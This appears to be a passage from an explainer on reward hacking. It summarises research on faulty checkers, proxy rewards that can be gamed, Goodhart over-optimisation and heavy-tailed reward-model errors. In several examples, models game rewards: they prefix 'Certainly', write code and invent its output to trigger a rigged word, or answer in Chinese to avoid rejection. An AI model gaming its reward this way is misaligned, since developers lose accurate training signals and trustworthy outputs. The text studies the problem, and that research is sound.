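Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic checker mistakes. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers, where they could check every answer, and deliberately added mistakes to the checker. Random mistakes only delayed learning. Systematic false negatives also only delayed it, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker wrongly rejected. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, one model began answering in Chinese, as Gupta and Joshi report.

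Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers close enough to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so almost every attempt earned the full reward and learning stalled. When the checker passed any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no mistakes. The model put the word in front of mostly correct working. The rigged word "python", described earlier, did far more damage because it led the model to write code and invent its output, which interfered with solving the problem.

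Egashira and colleagues found that a lower error rate was not always safer. One pattern of mistakes caused a collapse when it occurred on only one side of the right answer, but only a plateau when the same mistakes also occurred on the other side. A likely reason is that a policy aiming for the middle of the accepted range still aims for the right answer when the range is symmetrical.

In the table of imitation rounds, J averaged 0.85, but it was −0.1 for one group of failures because the judge accepted all of them and only 90% of successes. Training favours whatever the judge accepts most often, and J averaged over all failures can be high even when that is a group of failures.

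Gupta and Joshi report that with a perfect checker used every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models kept producing the rigged words.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is usually no proxy that is simpler than the true reward and never misleading. Their cleaning robot example shows an exception. Suppose the robot earns a reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, while its owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot either cleans each room or leaves it, more reward never means a worse result, because the kitchen is worth no more to the owner than either of the other rooms.

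This changes once the robot can randomize its actions. If it cleans only the attic, it earns a reward of 1, and its work is worth 1 to the owner. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time, it earns an average reward of only 0.9, but its work is worth 1.9.

The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so a reward function is a direction in the space of these frequencies. If the proxy and the true reward point in different directions, and a policy can change slightly in any direction, some small change raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The only safe proxies are a constant reward and one that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This remains true when considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

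A useful proxy that cannot mislead is more often possible when the set of policies is finite. The original paper says that one always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line. The correction is needed because, if there are only two policies and the true reward is higher for one, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees completely with the true reward or ranks them in the wrong order.

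The theorem applies to policies that can vary freely in every situation. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent may fall outside the theorem. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of restricted policies allow safe proxies and others do not. They also say their definition is arguably too strict. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking but does not predict how often hacking happens.

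### Why true performance rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain over-optimisation. Suppose an answer's content can range from 0 to 1 and its length from 0 to 3. The answer's true value is content − 0.2 × length, but the proxy is content + length. Training follows the steepest path up the proxy.

| Stage | Content | Length | Proxy | True value |
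|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Content reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| End | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 |

At first, content improves quickly enough to outweigh the harm from added length. Once content reaches its limit, training can raise the proxy only by adding length. In the theory, the axes are action frequencies instead of content and length, but the limits work the same way.

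This leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A change in the policy at an angle φ to the proxy could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward. Beyond 90 degrees, the true reward falls. Training should therefore stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction

In the example, the angle is 56 degrees and the proxy's direction, (1, 1), has a length of 1.41, so the threshold is 1.18. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance in the first stage and 1 in the second, which is below the threshold, so training stops at the peak. If the developer had assumed an angle of at most 40 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.91 and training would have continued past the peak.

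The rule can also stop training too early. If the true value were content + 0.2 × length, the same threshold would stop training at a true value of 1.2 when 1.6 was achievable.

Karwowski and colleagues tested thousands of pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but using it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. For a language model, nobody can calculate the frequency of every action in every possible text. Estimating the angle would also require a trusted evaluation of the true reward, which developers lack when they use a learned score.

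### Extreme scores and the KL penalty

The proxy can rise a lot even when the KL divergence is very small, if the scorer sometimes makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true value plus error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a fraction 10/t of a policy's outputs have an error above t. These outputs raise the average score by about 10 or more, however large t is. The table compares a heavy-tailed error distribution, where the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, where it is e^(−t).

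| Error above | Share of outputs | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy could behave normally 99.99% of the time, stay extremely close to its starting point, and still gain 10 points of reward with no improvement in true value. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

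This cannot happen when the score is limited to a fixed range, as with a judge that gives scores from 0 to 1. Such a judge can still reward a policy that fails every time, as the 4.6-nat example shows. GRPO also limits the effect of extreme scores, because no attempt in a group of 16 can have an advantage above 3.87.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores mostly had light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of outputs would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse cases.

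If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually raises true value without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the scorer is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores vary widely for mediocre outputs and are exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre outputs that were overrated by chance, so selecting for high scores doesn't improve quality.
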